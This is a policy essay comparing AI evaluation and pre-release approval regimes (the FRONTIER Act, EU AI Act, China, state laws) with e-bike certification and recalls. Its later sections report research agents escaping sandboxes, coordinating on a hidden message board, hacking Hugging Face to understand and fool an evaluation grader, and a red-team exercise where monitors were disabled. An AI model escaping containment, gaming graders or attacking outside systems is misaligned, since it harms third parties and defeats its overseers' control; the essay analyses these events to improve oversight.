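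The institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began. Staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular paused its evaluations, added safeguards to the test environment and began writing a guide to safe testing. Affected organisations were notified. OpenAI planned to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation, passwords, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents.

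Some of the necessary precautions are simple. Before each test, an evaluator can try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. It can also give fictional targets names ending in ".test", which internet authorities have reserved so that no real website can use them.

Clearer instructions help but are not enough. In the institute's later experiment with GPT-6 Astra, a few runs still included attacks on outside targets even though the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

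A model tested in complete isolation cannot download tools, so it may seem less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. Evaluators can reduce this problem by copying common tools into the isolated network. An accreditation standard could allow live internet access only when the evaluator shows that copied tools are not enough, and require continuous monitoring and an automatic stop.

Accreditation would also need a rule on reporting accidents. Under SB 813, California's agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when it writes its procedures for suspending an IVO. But the AI Security Institute and Irregular both told OpenAI about their own incidents, and evaluators may be less open if they could lose their designation over a report. The agency could encourage reporting by penalising concealment much more heavily than a promptly reported accident.

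## Who can stop a release after a failed test

An e-bike battery that fails its tests cannot legally go on sale in New York City until a later version passes. Only a law can give someone the power to stop a release, and most AI laws don't, so a developer can usually release a model that does badly in an evaluation. This would be true even with better assessors.

### Consequences, from mildest to strictest

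| What can follow a bad result | Law or proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the developer decides | Connecticut's IVO pilot | Enacted, voluntary |
| An audit report, with no bar on release | Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
| A fine for breaking a disclosure duty | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force in California, and from January 2027 in New York |
| A court order | One version of Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Proposal |
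| A demand to restrict or withdraw the model, backed by fines | EU AI Act | In force |
| A temporary government ban | FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress |
| A ban until the product passes | China's rules for public AI services, and New York City's e-bike law | In force |

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. Illinois makes the assessment compulsory, but a bad result does not block a release. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A model released just after one audit could be on the market for most of a year before the next.

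California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers are fined for breaking a duty, such as by hiding an incident, not for having a dangerous model. A developer that finds a severe risk and discloses it accurately has complied, unless it committed in its framework to hold the model back.

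The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Those that sign the EU's Code of Practice also commit to using independent outside evaluators and to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model around its release. They may skip the outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

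No EU official has to approve a model before its release, but the EU has strong market surveillance powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse.

China comes closest to pre-market approval. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the government. A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks, such as acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions. The company may run the tests itself or hire a third party. The tests mostly concern politically sensitive, illegal or discriminatory content, so a model could pass them and still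 help someone carry out a cyberattack.

None of the American or European laws requires pre-market approval in the strict sense. Even the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would ban a release only if the developer refused to take part in government testing, not if the model failed the tests.

### Coverage and pass mark in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

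| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by its launch, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor each year to check compliance |
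| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The revenue thresholds leave a gap. A new company that had spent $20 billion on a model but earned less than $50 million would be in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an assessor. The computing threshold could leave another, because the bill lets the government raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training became ten times more efficient, a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 5 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the bill.

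One clause bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles an approval rule, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day.

The IVO judges whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, this means enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must happen in certain ways, such as through a biological weapon that the model helped to make.

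Suppose a model brings $200 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so the model passes. At 3%, the loss is $300 billion and the model fails. Current tests cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts. A battery laboratory has an easier job because it doesn't have to weigh an e-bike's usefulness against the risk of fire.

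### How an IVO would get and lose its licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, and how it would prescribe fixes, check them, and keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

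The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departed from the plan, neglected its legal duties or lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate mitigation, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give the IVO a good reason to report problems, but the developer would still choose and pay it.

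The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that had room to take on a client. That should prevent a shortage of assessors like the one the EU created for medical devices. But an Under Secretary who never licensed anyone could postpone the duty indefinitely.

### Access and reports

An IVO would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needed, so it would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. The developer could impose narrow security rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. The bill sets no minimum time for testing a model before launch.

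The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had fixed or planned to fix, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government its response and publish a redacted copy.

The developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day it failed to hire an IVO, provide access or file its response. The bill sets no fine for ignoring the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that requirement is in the part of the bill on licensing IVOs, so it may not apply to developers. A court could order a developer to follow its own safety framework, but the order would help only if the framework is specific enough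 to enforce.

### One model's path through the deadlines

Suppose a very large developer releases a model called Heron on 1 May and publishes the required report that day. It does not have to wait for its IVO. On 20 May the IVO finds a reliable way around Heron's safeguards and determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk because it could help someone build a biological weapon. The dates below are deadlines unless marked as assumed.

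| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 May | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours |
| 26 May (assumed) | The Secretary issues a provisional order suspending Heron |
| 27 May | The IVO sends a supplemental report to the government and the developer, within seven days |
| 5 June | The developer applies for a hearing, within 10 days of the order |
| 5 July | The Secretary holds the hearing and rules, within 30 days of the application |
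| 8 July (assumed) | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 10 July | The provisional order would have lapsed, after 45 days |
| 6 October | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary has no deadline for acting on the referral and no duty to act. If the Secretary took six weeks to decide, Heron would stay on sale during that time.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, so a ruling on 5 July would leave five days to issue one. If the Secretary missed that deadline, a second provisional order would need materially different facts. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new written finding each time.

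If the IVO thought the risk was serious but not imminent, Heron would probably stay on sale throughout the procedure. The developer would reply to the supplemental report by 3 June, the IVO would give its opinion by 10 June, and the developer would write to the government by 17 June. The procedure would then end, even if the IVO considered the developer's fixes inadequate.

The Secretary's power to act therefore depends largely on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On a broad reading, any material risk that exists today is "present", so the Secretary could act without evidence that an attack was near. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by choosing one meaning.

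An emergency order can cover development and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could stop a model before launch if the IVO found the danger in time. Each day of violation could cost up to $10 million, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. But the government has to justify the ban, so an AI model stays on the market if the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is in AI testing. A pacemaker would stay off the market in that case, because its maker has to persuade the FDA to approve it.

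### Immunity for assessors

If an assessed model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from a federal law on emergency medicines and vaccines. Under that definition, the victim must show an intentional wrong that disregarded an obvious risk of harm.

The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, but could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal. An IVO that followed the rules would automatically win. Nobody could sue it for property damage, however large.

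The case for immunity is that no assessor could pay for a catastrophe. A non-profit with $20 million in assets cannot compensate for a $1 billion disaster, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. The non-profit might then leave a field that already has too few assessors. Unlimited liability would also add little deterrence, because the non-profit would be bankrupt whether the claim was for $20 million or $20 billion.

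This is a better argument for capping liability than for near-total immunity. Congress could, for example, make a careless IVO liable for up to ten times its annual fee from the developer. An IVO with a $1 million fee could then lose at most $10 million, a serious loss but one that might be insurable. Under the current text, a careless IVO mainly risks its licence. The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings but sets no fine for doing so.

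### Progress in Congress and conflict with state law

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

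On 19 November the lead Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the details may change. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

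Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, called the July bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" but wanted improvements (Capitol Releases). Other commentators see larger problems. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that a single line in the definitions creates the position of Under Secretary, on which most of the regime depends. The bill also gives the office no money except registration fees, which are meant to cover only the cost of registration. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the sponsors for dropping the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Under the July text, an engineer could confidentially report a dangerous model to the government but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

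The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. The word "new" could be read to mean that laws already in force would survive. California's register of auditors might also survive, since it places duties on auditors rather than developers.

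The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. If it overrode the Illinois law in 2027, it would cancel the state's compulsory audits before they began. The federal compliance audits would start a year after enactment, and IVO assessments would probably start later.

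### Government access and export controls in June 2026

The federal government has already taken frontier models off the market without a law like the FRONTIER Act. The executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which restrict technology transfers to other countries and foreign nationals. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

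The argument for that description is that a developer can no longer treat the government's requests as optional. If officials ask for another two weeks before a company launches a model, the company can legally refuse, but it knows that the Commerce Department removed a competitor's models for 19 days. Most companies would wait, so the government would have as much control over the launch date as a licensing agency has.

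However, a licence is a permission that the law requires, and no law requires developers to apply for one before releasing a model. Two episodes in one month may also reflect unusual concerns about particular models rather than a lasting system. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign users, so they give the government an uncertain basis for controlling what Americans may use.

The second view is correct about the law, so this is not strictly pre-market approval, but the first probably better predicts how a developer will behave. The arrangement has the main power of a licensing system but lacks the parts that make that power predictable, such as a published standard or an independent assessor. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information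 on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of improvisation by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other action taken mainly for that reason. The government could still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping an advanced model from a foreign military, so the outcome of a dispute like Anthropic's could depend on which reason a court believed.

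### Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals

In 2024 Anthropic called for mandatory tests but did not say who could stop a release. By June 2026 it wanted governments to have the power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). Its full proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending threshold would bring in well-funded companies without revenue, which largely escape the FRONTIER Act.

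Every covered developer would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models, question the company and publish a review. A government agency could then act in any of four situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
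- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. If an evaluator had only three days with one model, the agency might be able to block the release of the next one, which would give developers a strong reason to allow evaluators enough time. A developer with no outstanding violations could still release a model without asking anyone, so this isn't pre-market approval.

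Anthropic also offers ways to restrict the agency, by making it ask a court for each remedy or by letting it act only on the listed violations and not on its own view of the risk. The second restriction would make political misuse harder, but it could stop the agency from acting on a danger that intelligence officials had found and the evaluator had missed. To discourage developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. It presents most of these powers and limits as options, and says that governments could start with a lighter version.

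OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on models' capabilities, but the assessor it proposes could not block a release. Its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research and others also leave the release decision with the company. Publishing a critical report might still put some pressure on the company by worrying customers or prompting a lawsuit. That pressure is weakest when the model is very profitable and the danger falls mainly on people who are not customers.

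A good reason not to give assessors a veto is that a developer with billions of dollars at stake would put far more pressure on an assessor that could stop its launch than on one that could only criticise it. Product certifiers separate testing from the decision to certify for similar reasons. However, this supports giving the release decision to a public authority rather than leaving it with the developer.

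### Objections to a power to block releases

Waiting for approval would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. A review is worth the delay if

p × H > D

where p is the chance that the review prevents a disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do, and D is the cost of the delay to society. Suppose a month's delay costs $300 million. To justify it by preventing a $1 billion disaster, the review would need more than a 30% chance of success. For a $1 trillion disaster, 0.03% would be enough. Approval therefore makes most sense for a short list of extreme risks. For ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that gives poor financial advice, later enforcement is usually cheaper.

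The harm from delay also depends on the model. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, holding it back may leave hospitals and power companies exposed to attackers who have other tools. A regulator could reduce this harm by giving defenders early access while the review continued. FRONTIER Act orders could do this, since they can be limited to particular users or purposes.

Officials could abuse the power to block models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would decide whether to block a model, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A final order would require a technical assessment only if the Secretary had published relevant methods, so the Secretary could avoid the assessment by publishing none. Until a final order existed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional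 grounds. A hostile Secretary could therefore ruin a product launch with a weak case, even if the provisional order lapsed after 45 days.

The bill has some protections. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, show the developer the evidence and prove the case at a hearing, although the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. A federal court could later overturn a final order. Allowing a judge to review provisional orders within a few days would add protection with little delay. The opposite danger is that a Secretary who is too close to the industry ignores an IVO's warning. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a week would make an ignored warning harder to hide.

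Current tests can prove that a model is dangerous but rarely that it is safe enough, which is a stronger objection to strict approval than to emergency bans. A government could therefore adopt a power to stop dangerous models now and require approval for particular risks as the tests improve.

Foreign developers are harder to control. The FRONTIER Act applies to any sufficiently large developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so it could reach a Chinese company that sells access to its model in the United States. If the company published the model's weights, an order might stop an American website from working with it to distribute the files, but would not reach anyone who had already downloaded them. Critics can fairly argue that strict rules would then burden American companies while a similar foreign model stayed available. The rules would still matter whenever an American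 model was ahead, because even a few months' delay could give defenders time to prepare.

Open-weight models released by American developers present the same problem, because a 90-day ban achieves little once thousands of people have copies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that decided to release a frontier model's weights would have to assess the catastrophic risk and publish a report, but would not need anyone's permission. If Congress wanted strict pre-market approval for only one kind of release, releasing the weights of the most capable models would be the best choice.

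## Changes after approval and use before release

An e-bike certificate covers the design the laboratory tested. If the factory later switches to cheaper battery cells, the bikes still look the same and carry the same mark. AI models change more often than e-bikes, and developers also use them internally before release, when a rule about releases does not yet apply.

### Factory visits and repeat tests

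UL Solutions gives the manufacturer a written description of each certified product's construction. The factory may put the UL mark only on units that match this description. According to UL Solutions' *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, inspectors normally arrive unannounced, usually at least four times a year for electrical appliances and components. They compare products with the description, trace parts to their suppliers and review the factory's own tests. UL Solutions also occasionally takes samples from the factory or the open market. If marked products don't match the description, the manufacturer must fix them, remove the mark or scrap them.

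These visits catch many but not all substitutions. If a factory uses uncertified cells for four weeks in every 13, a visit on a random day has a 31% chance of falling in those weeks. With four such visits, the chance that at least one does is 77%.

US law on children's products (16 CFR part 1107) also requires a new test after a "material change". CPSC's *Material Change Testing* defines this as a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the source of parts that could affect compliance. If the maker of a wooden toy car changes its paint supplier, an outside laboratory has to test only the new paint. If the axle supplier changes, the whole car may need testing, because a loose axle could be a choking hazard. The manufacturer then issues a new certificate.

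Unchanged products also need repeat tests. CPSC's *Periodic Testing* sets a maximum interval of one year, which rises to two or three years for firms that do certain additional testing of their own. Firms should test more often if results are close to a limit or if they use equipment that wears out, such as a casting die.

The manufacturer decides whether a change is material. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires it to exercise due care, but a firm that wrongly believes two paints are equivalent may never send the new one to a laboratory.

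### The Rad Power Bikes warning

Recalls are for dangerous products that have already reached buyers. In November 2025, CPSC (2025) told owners to stop using certain batteries from Rad Power Bikes, an American e-bike company. It knew of 31 reported fires, 12 of which had caused about $734,500 in property damage. Some fires started while the battery was in storage. The commission said the risk was greatest after the battery or its wiring had been exposed to water and debris.

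Rad refused the recall that CPSC wanted, saying that replacing every battery would immediately put it out of business. It also said that the batteries had passed independent laboratory tests twice, the second time during the investigation. Bromley quotes the company's claim that incidents affected "a fraction of one per cent" of the batteries in *Rad Power Bikes' batteries pose fire hazard warns CSPC*.

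A laboratory's report of no fires and owners' reports of fires can both be accurate. If one battery in 1,000 eventually catches fire, a laboratory that tests ten has a 99% chance of seeing no fire, and its tests may not reproduce years of rain and dirt. Owners' reports are therefore an essential check on the original approval.

CPSC's warning was weaker than a recall. Federal law bans the sale of recalled products, but a warning alone does not ban sales or give owners a refund. Chinese manufacturers have also refused recalls. CPSC (2026) warned about Ridstar e-bikes after 11 reports of fire. The agency also warned about an uncertified conversion battery from Unit Pack Power after 13 reports of overheating, including seven fires.

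### Counterfeit marks and online sales

Certifiers make follow-up visits only to factories they know about, so a seller can avoid them by printing a fake mark. In January 2026, Amazon and UL sued four companies and one individual over seven e-bike and e-scooter models that allegedly carried false UL marks. Bicycle Retailer's *Amazon and UL win suit over false UL certifications* (2026) reports that the case ended in July with a permanent injunction against using the marks. Bicycle Retailer had earlier counted five similar lawsuits from December 2025. Lawsuits can stop particular sellers, but they are slow, and new listings take only minutes to create.

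Other sellers offer uncertified products. In the first 13 months of New York City's e-bike law, the city's consumer agency issued more than 275 violations to physical shops and more than 25 to online retailers, according to New York City Council's *Strengthened Regulations Now Allow City to Shut Down Repeat Violators* (2024). The agency also sent online retailers 40 cease-and-desist letters. Streetsblog NYC's *Amazon Stops Selling Illegal Batteries After City Cease-and-Desist Letter* (2023) found that after one such letter, Amazon stopped selling uncertified batteries to New Yorkers but was still shipping uncertified e-bikes.

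Holding the marketplace responsible would be more efficient than pursuing each seller. CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies* describes a ruling that Amazon was legally a distributor because it had stored and shipped more than 400,000 dangerous products for outside sellers, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. Amazon (2025) challenged the ruling in court, arguing that the commission was expanding its authority through a single case when it should have written a general rule.

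Customs officers can also stop products at the border. Since 8 July 2026, importers of most regulated consumer products have had to file compliance certificates electronically, according to the CPSC. Freshly Charged's *UL Certified E-Bikes* (2026) notes that this check does not cover e-bike batteries, because there is no federal battery standard for a certificate to cite.

### When an AI model changes after its test

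Developers often replace a model with a new checkpoint, a version of the weights saved after further training. They also change the software around the model, which can make the system behave very differently even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. Removing them would presumably raise the rate, so a rule that covered only new weights would miss some of the most important changes.

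Charnock and colleagues recommend a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. Developers would need to know what counts as material, and the table lists some possible triggers.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Further training can add abilities or weaken refusals | A short screen every time, and a full test if scores move by a set amount |
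| Fine-tuning by customers | A customer's data can train the model out of refusing | A test of the fine-tuning service before it opens |
| New tools | A model that could only describe an attack may now be able to carry it out | Any new kind of access, such as the internet or a bank account |
| Weaker safeguards | The approval may have depended on them | Any removal or loosening |
| Published weights | Anyone can make all of these changes | A full test before publication |

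Suppose a developer updates its model every month and a full assessment takes six weeks. If every version must pass before release, the assessments take 72 weeks of work a year, more than one team can do. With two teams, each version still reaches customers six weeks late, after the next version is finished. If the developer instead releases each version immediately, customers will have moved to a newer one by the time the assessor reports.

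A better arrangement would be two full assessments a year and a two-day screen for each of the other ten updates, for a total of about 16 weeks of work. The screen should compare each update with the last fully assessed version. Suppose a five-point rise on a biology test triggers a new full assessment, and each update adds two points. The third update would trigger one because it scores six points above the last fully assessed version. If each update were compared only with the previous month's model, the rise would always be two points and none would trigger a full assessment.

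This system would still miss a new danger that the screen doesn't measure. Developers would also have a reason to make changes to parts of the system that the triggers don't cover.

### Use inside the company

A developer's staff may use a model long before an assessor tests it for release. Secure AI Now's commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says that companies often use their most capable models internally for months before the public gets them. The models may write code and run experiments with access to the company's own systems, and some never go on sale.

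In early 2026, the evaluator METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR concluded that periodic assessments of a whole company looked "much more promising" for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at its public launch.

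### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not allowed to use the internet or contact each other. They could install software through an internal service. On 12 May, an agent left a note in that service asking the others for a missing file. By 26 May, an agent had found a way to reach the internet through the service.

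An OpenAI team noticed messages and internet access in late May. But when heavy agent activity crashed the service in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication mattered. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the messages, and resumed its hacking evaluations.

One of these was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, some of which were impossible. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks created a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days.

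Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would check how they had obtained the data, which OpenAI's version did not do. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked so they could fool it.

The agents used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to take control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then continued when a different agent posted "GO". Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging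 Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had been looking for test solutions, but METR found that they were mostly trying to understand the grader. This matters for prevention because securing the answers better would not have removed that goal. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the evidence on those comes only from OpenAI.

### What a test at release could have prevented

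A test at release would not have covered the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The misbehaviour also began during training, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. A law requiring more hacking evaluations but not better containment could cause more such accidents.

An outside evaluator, METR, did test the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. It published its pre-deployment evaluation on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. This model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. The model's agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

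OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it uses in its products. Suppose a model attacks outside systems in one run in 100 without safeguards and one in 10,000 with them. An assessor who ran the protected version 300 times would have a 97% chance of seeing no attack. That result would be fair evidence about the public product but almost no evidence about the risk from running the unprotected version inside the company.

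A release test could have prevented a different accident, one that happened after release. If OpenAI had decided to sell the research model, an assessor might have discovered how far it would go to finish an impossible task, and a regulator with the power to block the sale could have kept it from millions of customers.

### Earlier checks

One remedy is to require an assessment before a developer uses a model internally. It is hard to decide when this should happen, because the first warning signs at OpenAI appeared during training, when there was no finished model to approve. An assessor could instead approve the conditions for training and testing. Before training or testing a powerful model with tools, the developer would have to show that its sandboxes can contain the model, that monitors are running, and that someone on duty can stop the work.

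OpenAI has since adopted some of these precautions. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

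Monitors can also fail. In METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, a researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, the closest equivalent to a model's written reasoning.

Continuous assessment, for example by embedded assessors, would give outsiders a chance to notice what the company overlooked. Occasional visits are less reliable. Sixty days passed between the first note and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a visit on one random day each quarter would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling in that period. The assessor would then have had to find the messages among an enormous number of logs and persuade the company to act.

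Incident reporting needs fewer people. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Reports often come too late for the people already harmed, but the Hugging Face incident began with a near miss. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access within days, outsiders could have known about it six weeks before the break-in. A rule limited to incidents that caused damage would not have covered that earlier access. Government powers over internal use, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, also depend on officials learning of the danger in time.

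In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group of customers first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. It can do the same internally by starting with a few staff and no internet connection. Staging limits the damage from common failures but often misses rare ones. If a model fails dangerously once in a million tasks, a first stage of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing no failure.

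### Models that nobody can recall

After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. A developer can likewise withdraw a public model that runs only on its own computers, and every customer loses access at once. That is much easier than recalling batteries, which requires finding the owners and persuading them to respond.

Published weights are much harder to recall than batteries. Most people with a dangerous battery want to avoid a fire, so they have a reason to respond to a recall. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to delete it and can pass on perfect copies. The developer cannot inspect those copies, and filters on its own servers do not apply to them.

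Before the weights are published, the assessor therefore has to anticipate what other people will do to the model. They should retrain a copy to remove its refusals, connect it to the best available tools, and leave a margin for better future tools. The developer could also let customers use the model on the developer's own computers for several months before publishing the weights, so that it could still withdraw the model if they found a serious problem. That trial would not replace the assessor's work, because customers who cannot freely retrain a model will not discover everything a retrained copy can do.
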